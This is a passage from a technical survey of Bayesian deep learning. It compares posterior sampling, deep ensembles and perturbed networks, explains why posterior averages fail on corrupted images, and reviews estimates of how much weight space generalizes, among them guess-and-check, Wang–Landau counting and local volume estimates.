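Zhang and colleagues also tested inputs unlike the training data by applying a three-layer network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits to notMNIST, a set of images of letters. No digit label is right for a letter, so they wanted the averaged prediction to spread evenly over the ten classes. They measured the spread by entropy, which is zero when one class gets all the probability and 2.3 nats when all ten get equal shares. The cyclical samplers gave fewer low-entropy predictions than ordinary SGLD, ordinary training or snapshot ensembles. The researchers attributed this to the modes making different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

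The test supports that explanation only indirectly. Suppose one network assigns probability 0.99 to "3" and another assigns 0.99 to "8". Their average is close to an even split. Two networks that each assign about 0.5 to both digits give nearly the same average, even though their predictions agree. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the individual networks' predictions.

### Samples near one network and networks trained separately

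Fort and colleagues made that comparison in 2019. On CIFAR-10 they trained a small convolutional network with 64% test accuracy, a medium one with 71%, and a ResNet-20 with 90%. They trained each from several random starts and measured how often the resulting networks disagreed. Then they took a single trained network and generated others near it in four ways:

- They moved the weights by various distances in random directions.
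- They applied dropout at various rates.
- They drew each weight independently from a Gaussian fitted to its values late in training.
- They drew all the weights together from a Gaussian that kept only the main directions in which they had moved late in training.

These networks are random perturbations of one solution. They are not draws from the posterior, although two of the methods resemble common approximations to it.

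Perturbing a network usually lowers its accuracy, so Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement, divided by the error rate, against accuracy. They also derived two reference curves. Take a reference network with 90% accuracy on ten classes and a second network with 85%. If the second is the first with some of its labels flipped at random, flipping 5.6% of them is enough to produce the lower accuracy, so the two disagree on 5.6% of images. If the second network's mistakes are instead unrelated to the first's, the disagreement is

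0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.15 × 8/9 = 0.23.

The terms cover the images that only the second network gets right, those that only the first gets right, and those that both get wrong but label differently. Dividing by the second network's error rate gives 0.38 for the flipped labels and 1.56 for the unrelated mistakes.

At a given accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than any of the four kinds of perturbed network, though less than the upper curve. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The perturbed networks could be far from the original in weight space and still make similar predictions.

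The difference was larger on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues drew five networks by each method and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far their predicted probabilities spread around the average. The gap between separate training and perturbation grew as they corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images more heavily. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that contains none of CIFAR-10's classes, the divergence was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.155 for networks perturbed along random directions and 0.034 for those drawn from the Gaussian with independent weights. The perturbed networks did differ from one another on unfamiliar images, but someone who studied only them would greatly underestimate the range of behaviour that repeated training produces.

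Fort and colleagues also tested separately the two main things a seed sets, the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing the initial weights affected predictions more, in line with the later experiments on pools of 100 networks. Data order mattered more at high learning rates. Two runs with the same initial weights and the same batches still gave slightly different predictions on graphics processors, but identical ones on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

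Finally, they ran Zhang and colleagues' code to compare cycles with separate training. With a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks from different cycles of one run were less diverse than networks trained from different random starts, a statistically significant difference in each case. Fort and colleagues suggested that the shared starting point limits how far later cycles can diverge.

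### Low-loss paths between different functions

Earlier researchers had found that two separately trained networks can usually be joined by a curved path of low loss, even when the loss is high along the straight line between them. Fort and colleagues built such a path by starting from points on the straight line between two trained networks and minimizing the training loss from each one, which produced a chain of well-fitting networks. Accuracy stayed roughly constant along the path, but the predictions changed, so a low-loss path between two networks doesn't show that they are versions of one solution.

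The two-feature classifier from the first section shows why this can happen. Along the line from the weights (1.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 3.35), its training loss stays constant, but the score of the new input (3, −1) falls steadily from 4 to −1.7, changing sign about 70% of the way along. The training loss is an average over only the training examples, so it can stay constant along a path while the outputs on other inputs change. A connected low-loss region can therefore contain many functions, and counting basins would miss them.

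A sampler may not follow a low-loss path even when one exists. A chain moves largely at random, so it may take a very long time to find a narrow path among millions of directions. Experiments are needed to show whether a real chain can travel between different functions.

### Near-exact sampling on CIFAR-10

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes the most thorough attempt of this period to sample a realistic image classifier's posterior. The researchers used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, called hybrid Monte Carlo in the previous section. This method gives the weights a random velocity, simulates their motion over the energy surface with exact gradients, and then accepts or rejects the end point.

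The network was a ResNet-20 whose normalization layers treat each image separately, because batch normalization makes the images in a batch depend on each other. The training set was 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, which divide evenly among 512 TPUs. The researchers did not use data augmentation (random crops and flips) because it leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning. Partly because of the lack of augmentation, ordinary training reached only 83% accuracy. The prior had variance 1/5 for every weight, and the temperature was 1.

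Each sample required a long simulated path. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a path of length πσ/2 ends at a point independent of its start. The researchers set σ to the prior's value of 0.447, which gives a length of 0.702. At a step size of 0.00001, one sample took 70,248 steps, each with a full pass through the data. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took about 61 million passes in total, compared with 500 for a single ordinary network. One sample took about an hour on all 512 TPUs.

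The chains mixed much better in their predictions than in their weights. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, and for 98% on a second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.

The samples within a chain varied a lot, so the chains did not agree merely because every sample computed nearly the same function. On some test images, successive samples alternated between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. A chain of this kind is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, so the researchers concluded that the posterior contains connected regions with many different functions. This is consistent with the low-loss paths that Fort and colleagues built. Fort and colleagues also found that small random changes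 to one network gave similar functions, but that result does not extend to a whole connected region, because a chain that travelled much further within one found different functions.

The evidence for good mixing is weaker on images unlike the training data. When the researchers compared the averaged predictions of one chain with those of the other two, the top labels agreed on 94% of ordinary test images but only 86% of corrupted ones. Most of that drop coincides with a rise in errors, and short chains add some sampling noise, but R̂ measured on ordinary images cannot show whether the chains had converged for unusual ones.

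### How close cheaper methods come

The researchers used these samples as a reference to check how well methods that need less computation reproduce the posterior's average predictions. "Agreement" in the table is the share of images on which a method's top label matches the reference. "Distance" is the total variation between the method's predictions and the reference's. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, which applies distortions such as noise, blur and fog at five strengths.

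| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Distance | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Distance, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| One network, SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% | 0.214 |
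| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% | 0.194 |

The first row compares one chain with the other two, so it shows roughly the best match a method could achieve. SGLD and the deep ensemble were about equally close to the reference, with SGLD slightly closer in predicted probabilities and the ensemble matching more labels on corrupted images. Cyclical SGHMC came closest on every measure. Every method's labels differed from the reference's on at least 19% of the corrupted images.

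A deep ensemble did as well as SGLD, even though it does not try to sample the posterior. The comparison was between averages, and very different collections of networks can have the same average, so the result does not show that the ensemble contains each kind of function in the posterior's proportions.

The accuracies on corrupted images were more surprising. The near-exact sampler was more than six percentage points better than a single ordinary network on clean images, but no better on corrupted ones, where the deep ensemble and SGLD were both far more accurate. Under the strongest pixelation, the posterior average was right on 44% of images and ordinary training on 69%. The posterior average still had some value off-distribution, because its low confidence was a slightly better sign than a deep ensemble's that an image came from another dataset.

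### Why posterior averages fail on corrupted images

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explained the failure with an example from MNIST. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are always black, which means an input value of zero. Consider one hidden unit in the first layer, with pixel values xᵢ, weights wᵢ and bias b:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

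Suppose pixel k is zero in every training image. Its weight w_k is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood of the training labels. If the prior treats w_k as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule splits into two factors:

posterior(all weights) ∝ [likelihood × prior(other weights)] × prior(w_k)

The posterior for w_k is therefore exactly its prior, so each sample has a new random value for this weight, however much training data there is. This does no harm as long as the pixel stays black.

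If a corruption sets 100 of these dead pixels to 1, they add a random amount to each hidden unit's input. With the prior variance of 1/100 that the researchers used on MNIST, this amount has mean 0 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.01) = 1. It differs across hidden units and across samples.

Averaging over many samples does not cancel this noise. It would in a linear model, because positive and negative amounts balance, but a unit that outputs max(0, input) replaces negative inputs with 0. If the unit's input on the clean image is 0, its output is 0. After the corruption, its average output over samples is the mean of max(0, ξ) for a standard normal ξ, about 0.40. The average prediction therefore depends on pixels that carried no information in training.

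Ordinary training usually avoids the problem through weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The training data doesn't affect w_k, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero and the pixel has almost no effect on the network's output. A deep ensemble averages such networks, so it is robust too. This robustness comes mainly from the penalty, since without it the dead pixels' weights stay at their random starting values.

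The argument extends to any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If two pixels are always equal, adding an amount to one pixel's weight and subtracting it from the other's doesn't change the network's output on the training images, so the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. When noise changes the two pixels by different amounts, the output depends on that difference. In general, if every training input satisfies c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = c₀, one combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution.

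The two-feature classifier is an example of this. Both training inputs satisfy x₁ − 3x₂ = 0, and t measures the free direction. The input (3, −1) does not satisfy this equation, so the sampled solutions make different predictions for it.

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the image, so a dead pixel at the edge shares its weights with live pixels elsewhere. For these networks, the relation has to hold within every patch the filter covers. Izmailov and colleagues prove a matching result for patches.

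They also checked the predictions on trained networks. In directions along which the MNIST images barely vary, the sampled first-layer weights were spread almost exactly like the prior, while the weights from ordinary training were close to zero. When they added noise to the test images along the 50 directions of least variation, the posterior average lost accuracy, but the ordinary network's accuracy hardly changed. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

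Results on small training sets gave further support, because a few images satisfy many linear relations by chance. With 50 MNIST training images, the posterior average reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 66.4% for standard training. With 1,000 training images, both reached about 90%.

The account predicts that random noise should be especially harmful, since noise breaks linear relations, and that shifting or rotating an image should do less damage. Both predictions matched the experimental results. Blurring also hurt the sampled networks badly, which is harder to explain because blur removes fine detail from a patch instead of adding variation that the training images lacked.

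SGLD was the most accurate method in the table on corrupted images. If it had sampled the posterior correctly, it should have shared the reference sampler's weakness on them. "What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?" reports that SGLD's behaviour across the individual corruptions was closer to the deep ensemble's than to the reference sampler's. Its samples were probably not faithful draws from the posterior, even though it predicted well on ordinary images.

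### A prior that follows the inputs

Lowering the temperature to 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise but made little difference on average. Priors with heavier tails did not solve the problem either. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer that depends on how the training inputs vary:

first-layer weights ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. If the inputs have variance s² along one of their principal directions, the weights have prior variance αs² + ε along it. In directions where the inputs don't vary, s² is zero, so the prior keeps the weights close to zero, much as weight decay does in ordinary training. The prior uses the training images but not their labels. For a convolutional layer, Σ is the covariance of the image patches.

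This prior improved accuracy on most corruptions for a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, bringing both close to the accuracy of a deep ensemble of ten networks. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the sampled network was still less accurate than an ordinarily trained one. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior helped little until the researchers added a constraint on the sum of each filter's weights.

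The new prior did not help when the training data contained a misleading cue. In one test, the researchers changed ten pixels in the MNIST training images to reveal the correct label, then removed this cue at test time. A convolutional network reached 64.3% accuracy with the standard prior and 64.4% with the new one. A deep ensemble reached 73.0%, and a single network reached 48.6%. The misleading pixels vary widely in training, so the new prior allows them large weights.

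This remedy makes the average more robust by removing solutions from the distribution. In the two-feature classifier, the new prior would keep t near zero, and the 2% of solutions that follow the second feature would almost disappear, even though they would fit the training data exactly as well as before. A prior that gives good predictions may therefore be a poor choice for surveying the different functions that fit the data.

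### Chains that start from ensemble members

Later researchers mostly stopped treating chains and deep ensembles as rivals and combined them in the two-stage method described earlier, starting each chain from a separately trained network. The training runs provide solutions from different basins, and the chains then sample more solutions within each basin.

*Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two regression tasks, two image datasets and a small language-modelling task. Running SGHMC from each ensemble member improved on the plain ensemble in all five. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.5%, and the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct label rose from 0.74 to 0.77. These figures are for the best step size in a sweep, so they are somewhat optimistic.

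They also used information the optimizer gathered during training to give each part of the network its own step size. This made the chains less sensitive to the overall step size and often gave slightly better probabilities. A sampler that relearned these individual step sizes during sampling gained much less, with 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its step sizes became nearly the same in every chain, which Schlager and colleagues suspect made the ensemble less diverse. However, they measured only how similar the step sizes were, not how often the chains' predictions disagreed.

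*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, October 2026) compares the size of the two sources of variety in a different kind of network, a transformer that makes predictions for tables of data. Such a network trains on a huge number of synthetic tables. It then takes a new table with some labels missing and predicts them in one pass, without further training. The researchers can generate as much training data as they like, so one might expect separately trained networks to converge on the same function.

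Hülskamp and colleagues trained four networks at each of several amounts of data and found that the networks did not fully converge on the same predictions. The part of the error that comes from limited data shrank 30- to 50-fold over the range they tested. But beyond about 10,000 synthetic tables, the disagreement rate on real tables fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one design and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Increasing the network from 1.5 million to 9 million weights reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%.

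The comparison of variety between and within basins used the log-probability assigned to the correct labels on 30 real classification datasets. The table gives each method's relative improvement over its own baseline.

| Method | Baseline | Gain with 1,000 rows | Gain with 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 4 or 8 networks | Its average member | 1.7% to 3.1% | 1.8% to 2.8% |
| Gaussian fitted around one network | The centre of that Gaussian | 0.2% to 2.5% | none |
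| Chains from each ensemble member | The deep ensemble | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.4% |

The ranges cover four network sizes, and the networks trained on tables of at most 1,024 rows. The chains used the microcanonical sampler of Sommer and colleagues. A second sampler gave no reliable gain, even after a long search for good settings. Most of the useful variety was therefore between separately trained networks, as Fort and colleagues had found for images. Hülskamp and colleagues also trained eight full-size networks of 27.5 million weights for classification and eight for regression. The ensembles did better than their average member on all 51 datasets in one benchmark.

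The small gain from chains does not carry over directly to image classifiers. Hülskamp and colleagues had unlimited data, which gives no natural value for n in the posterior, so they had to choose how sharply the posterior concentrates around well-fitting weights. The chains of Schlager and colleagues made a larger difference on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images and so may leave more freedom inside each basin. For uncertainty estimates more broadly, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still rate deep ensembles as the standard to beat and find that the strongest methods cover several modes.

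The table-reading networks disagreed mostly on a small share of inputs, probably ones that are rare in the synthetic training data. They also disagreed more on datasets unlike anything the synthetic generator could produce. More data of the same kind made the networks agree on typical cases but reduced their disagreement much less on unusual ones.

For very small networks, nested sampling can measure how much of the posterior each kind of solution occupies. Deep ensembles and chains confined to their starting basins cannot do this. Nested sampling starts with points spread over the whole prior and repeatedly replaces the worst-fitting point with a better-fitting one, which lets it estimate the total probability of each mode. *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yallup, Handley and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a network with nine weights and biases, using 220 training points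 in two classes.

They found 14 prominent modes with nested sampling. After they restricted the prior to exclude reordered and sign-flipped copies of the same network, two modes remained, with different boundaries between the classes. One fitted the training data better, and the other did better on new data. Nested sampling weights the two modes by their posterior probabilities, which repeated training cannot determine, however many runs are made. They estimate, though, that the method becomes impractical beyond about a thousand weights, far fewer than any of the image classifiers here has.

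## Estimating how much of weight space generalizes

For networks too large for nested sampling, researchers have estimated a coarser quantity, the share of weight space occupied by solutions at each level of accuracy on held-out test data. In most of this work, a solution is a network that labels every training example correctly, whatever its exact loss.

A network generalizes if it is accurate on new examples from the training distribution. The *volume hypothesis* is the claim that, among weight settings with zero training error, those that generalize occupy far more volume than those that do not. If it is right, networks generalize mainly because of their architecture, and almost any method of reaching zero training error would find a solution that generalizes. The rival explanation is that such solutions are rare but SGD tends to find them.

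Some solutions fit the training data but generalize badly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, produced some by training small networks to fit 11 examples and get five test examples wrong. Ordinary SGD does not find such networks. Researchers disagree about whether this is because they occupy little of weight space or because SGD is biased against them.

### Guessing weights until they fit

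Chiang and colleagues removed SGD from the comparison with a method they call *guess-and-check*. It draws every weight at random and keeps the network only if it labels all the training data correctly. Because the guesses are independent, the method can't get stuck behind a barrier as a Markov chain can. The accepted networks are exact samples from the prior restricted to zero training error.

Guess-and-check is practical only with very few training examples because it needs so many guesses. Random labels would match 32 binary training labels about once in 4.3 billion tries, and each further example halves the chance. With so few examples, Chiang and colleagues found that guessed networks had about the same test accuracy as networks trained with SGD.

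Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 small convolutional networks by guessing weights and 2,000 by SGD, using 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, the guessed networks averaged 82.8% test accuracy and the trained ones 83.6%. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the guessed networks' accuracy stayed about the same.

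The scale of the weights does not affect guessing, because doubling all the weights in a layer of these networks doubles the outputs without changing any predicted label. But scale strongly affects SGD. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero once the predicted labels are right. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops near its starting point. The earlier comparison was therefore in effect between random networks and barely trained ones.

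Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but SGD improved the test accuracy of nearly all of them. So at this data size, the best-generalizing solutions occupy only a small part of the zero-error region, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

The two groups also disagreed about width. Chiang and colleagues had compared networks at equal normalized loss and reported that wider networks have a larger share of good solutions. Normalization is needed because larger weights lower the loss without changing any predicted label. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of the layers' weight norms. Peleg and Hein divided it by its steepest slope with respect to the input, which relates the loss to an image's distance from the boundary between classes. At equal normalized loss, wider guessed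 networks generalize better under the first normalization but worse under the second.

Average test accuracy needs no normalization. It hardly changed with width for guessed networks, but it rose with width for networks trained with SGD. The probability of guessing a solution also stayed the same as width increased. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guessed networks, and it either lowered the accuracy of SGD-trained networks or left it about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets of up to 32 images.

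### Entropy from molecular simulation

Physicists have long-established methods for estimating *entropy*, the logarithm of the volume available at a given energy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Ge Zhang, 2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that separates points on a spiral. The solutions with the largest volume had high test accuracy, and their accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

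Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as their energy, then simulated the atoms' motion to estimate the entropy at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. At low training loss, the highest-entropy networks generally had higher test accuracy than those trained with SGD (76% versus 68% on an MNIST task). The advantage faded in wide networks.

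This looks like the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, so they set out to measure volumes at training set sizes between those used for the two results.

### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. A network with N such weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume can be measured by counting settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that label A training images and Q test images correctly. With D training images, the solutions are the settings with A = D. The value of Q at which g(D, Q) peaks is the number of test images that a typical solution labels correctly.

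Checking all 2^N settings is impossible for tens of thousands of weights, and an ordinary random walk would almost never meet a solution. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which two physicists published in 2001, estimates g during a walk that its own estimates steer. It starts with g = 1 for every pair (A, Q), a multiplier f = e ≈ 2.718, and an empty table of visits. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few randomly chosen weights.
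2. Compute the new training and test accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g at the current pair by f, and record the visit.
5. Once the least-visited pair has at least about 80% of the average number of visits, clear the table and replace f with √f.

The run ends when f is very close to 1.

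Suppose one accuracy level contains a million times as many networks as another. The estimates of both counts start at 1, so the walk spends nearly all its time at the common level, and each visit multiplies that level's estimate by e. After about 14 visits, the estimate is a million times larger and the acceptance rule favours moves to the rare level by the same factor, so the walk then visits both levels about equally often. If an estimate falls too low, the walk visits that level more often, which raises the estimate again. As the multiplier shrinks, these corrections get smaller, and the ratio of the estimates settles at the ratio of the counts.

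The walk uses the test labels at every step, so it can measure volume but could not serve as a training method. It is also slow: the longest run took 645 hours, with nearly a billion steps per walk. Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a walk for each window on a separate graphics processor, and swapped networks between neighbouring walks. They covered only settings with at most five training errors and test accuracy in a ten-point band around the peak.

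### Binary networks with 30 to 600 training images

They measured three convolutional networks with ten output classes: a base network of 75,958 weights, a deeper one of 76,282, and a wider one of 151,862. For comparison, they trained the same designs with an algorithm for binary weights, using either the whole training set at each step (gradient descent) or small batches (SGD). Each cell below gives the percent test accuracy of the typical solution, gradient descent, and SGD, in that order.

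| Dataset and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
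| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

With 30 training images, the base network's typical solution on MNIST classifies 28.5% of test images correctly, while solutions found by gradient descent classify 58.7% correctly. This gap of 30.2 percentage points falls to 16.6 with 300 training images and 13.5 with 600. Between 30 and 300 images, the gap shrinks for every network and both training methods.

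The pattern is less regular between 300 and 600 images, where four of the twelve gaps grow. For the deeper network on MNIST, the gap to gradient descent grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points and the gap to SGD from 6.5 to 7.1. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap to SGD grows by about a point for both the base and deeper networks. The trained networks' accuracies often vary by several points between runs, so these increases and some of the decreases may be noise.

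The trend also depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio of errors or in percentage points. On MNIST, the base network's typical solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the relative advantage of gradient descent grows. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent still beats the typical solution in every cell of the table. The results therefore support a weaker claim than the volume hypothesis: typical solutions improve quickly with more data, and the gap in percentage points usually narrows.

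Dataset size also cannot fully explain why Yang and colleagues got a different answer. Their MNIST task had 250 training images, fewer than the 300 at which Pakman and colleagues still found a large advantage for gradient descent. But their network had only 362 weights, or 1.4 per image, compared with about 250 per image for the base network here. The amount of data may matter relative to the size of the network, which would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that the advantage fades as networks get wider.

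Evidence on how network shape affects generalization also conflicts, and there may be no general rule. Pakman and colleagues found that widening the network improved the typical solution in five of six cases, whereas Peleg and Hein had found almost no effect. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorization, a simple model that multiplies weight matrices together, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. Pakman and colleagues found that depth had mixed effects.

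Binary weights made these measurements possible, but nearly all networks in use have continuous weights. The training set was also tiny, at 600 images. Pakman and colleagues present the work as a study of basic geometry, not as a model of large-scale training.

### Why more data sharpens the density

In all six combinations of dataset and network, the peak of the density became narrower as the training set grew. A short calculation shows why. Let v(q) be the volume of networks with accuracy q on the training distribution, before any training data. A network with accuracy q labels n independent examples correctly with probability qⁿ. Averaged over possible training sets, the volume of solutions with accuracy q is therefore

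v(q) · qⁿ.

Fitting 30 examples multiplies the volume of 76% accurate networks by 1.5 relative to 75% accurate networks, and fitting 600 multiplies it by about 2,800. More data therefore moves the peak towards higher accuracy.

Increasing n also narrows the peak. The logarithm of the expression is log v(q) + n log q, and the data term, n log q, curves downward with curvature n/q². This curvature rises from about 370 to 680 to 1,070 across the base network's three MNIST peaks. The shape of v(q) also affects the width, so these figures do not predict the measured curves exactly.

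The same expression shows that a form of the volume hypothesis must hold with enough data. Suppose networks that compute the correct function occupy only 10⁻³⁰ of weight space. Networks with less than 90% accuracy that still fit all n training examples occupy, on average, at most 0.9ⁿ of it. After 656 examples this bound is smaller than 10⁻³⁰, so the correct networks occupy more of weight space than all the remaining poor ones together. Pakman and colleagues describe a related argument from learning theory, in which the amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of one over the correct function's share.

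How large that share is for real tasks is still an open question. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives a reason to expect it to be fairly large. Networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. Redundant weights are one cause. If a hidden unit outputs 0 for every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function. Functions that need fewer units leave more weights free, so they occupy more volume in weight space.

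Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Whether a network generalizes depends on the task as well as its weights. If the true rule is simple, the large-volume solutions tend to follow it, but if the labels are random, no solution generalizes, even with the same architecture.

### The volume around one trained network

Guessing and Wang–Landau walks are impractical for networks with millions of continuous weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead estimate only the volume of the region around one trained network in which its behaviour barely changes. They measure change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original and altered networks' predicted probabilities, and usually allow an average of at most 0.01 nats over a set of inputs.

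The method starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction, and searches for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. For a network with N weights, the region's ordinary volume is a known constant times the average of r^N over all directions. Some regions extend infinitely because some weights have no effect on the chosen inputs. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by the Gaussian distribution used to initialize the network. This gives the probability that randomly initialized weights land in the region.

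The exponent N makes this average very hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another contributes about 10^4,300 times as much. Rare, long directions account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample almost certainly misses them, so the estimate is far too low in practice. It is very unlikely to be far too high, since the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k.

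Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using the squared gradients that Adam, a common variant of SGD, tracks during training. Because overestimates are so unlikely, they can treat the version that gives the larger estimate as more accurate.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is one in 10^360,000,000. This is a loose lower bound, but it illustrates why no one can find such a network by guessing. The estimated volume also fell during training, as one would expect if the network was learning more detailed behaviour.

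To study generalization, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers, each with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. One, the "poisoned" network, had an extra training term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse, and the region around it had a smaller volume. This difference appeared even when they measured divergence only on clean training images, where the two networks performed alike. Early in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's only after about 30,000 steps, when their test losses also separated.

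This adds larger networks and continuous weights to the evidence, but it does not compare the total volumes that the hypothesis is about. Poor solutions might occupy smaller regions and still take up more space altogether, because there are so many more of them. On 100 test images with two possible labels, for example, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to assign the labels, and fewer than 170,000 of them contain at most three errors. Each accurate labelling would need a far larger average volume to make up for those numbers. (The local learning coefficient, a related measure, describes how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the tolerance tightens.)

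### Whether training selects by volume

Even exact volumes would not show how often training finds each kind of solution. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two questions with an identity. The probability that training ends in a region equals the region's volume under the starting distribution, multiplied by the average factor by which training raises or lowers the density there. For two regions A and B with equally low training loss,

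log[P(A)/P(B)] = log(volume ratio) + log(density ratio).

In the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, the second term is zero and training draws from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false, because SGD contracts the weights much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so its distribution within a basin has a different shape from the posterior. They consider it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given basin is roughly proportional to the basin's volume.

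Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the relationship directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by counting how often training produced each function. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even from odd MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified all of them correctly, then recorded its labels on 100 test images. Two runs counted as the same function if all 100 labels matched. They repeated the training a million times.

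They used a Gaussian process to estimate how often each function would appear by volume alone. Random networks approach this distribution over functions as their layers become very wide, and functions can be drawn from it without sampling weights. They drew a million functions, conditioned on the same training data.

The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. Of about 10^30 possible functions, the same few tens made up 90% of the results for both methods, and their probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimizers, for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, and for a network that classifies film reviews. The agreement became closer as they increased the MNIST training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

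Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images gives a good estimate of a function's probability. Two methods can therefore agree on the probabilities of many functions just by having similar error rates on each image. The comparison also relies on a formula for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein object that it does not apply to practical ones.

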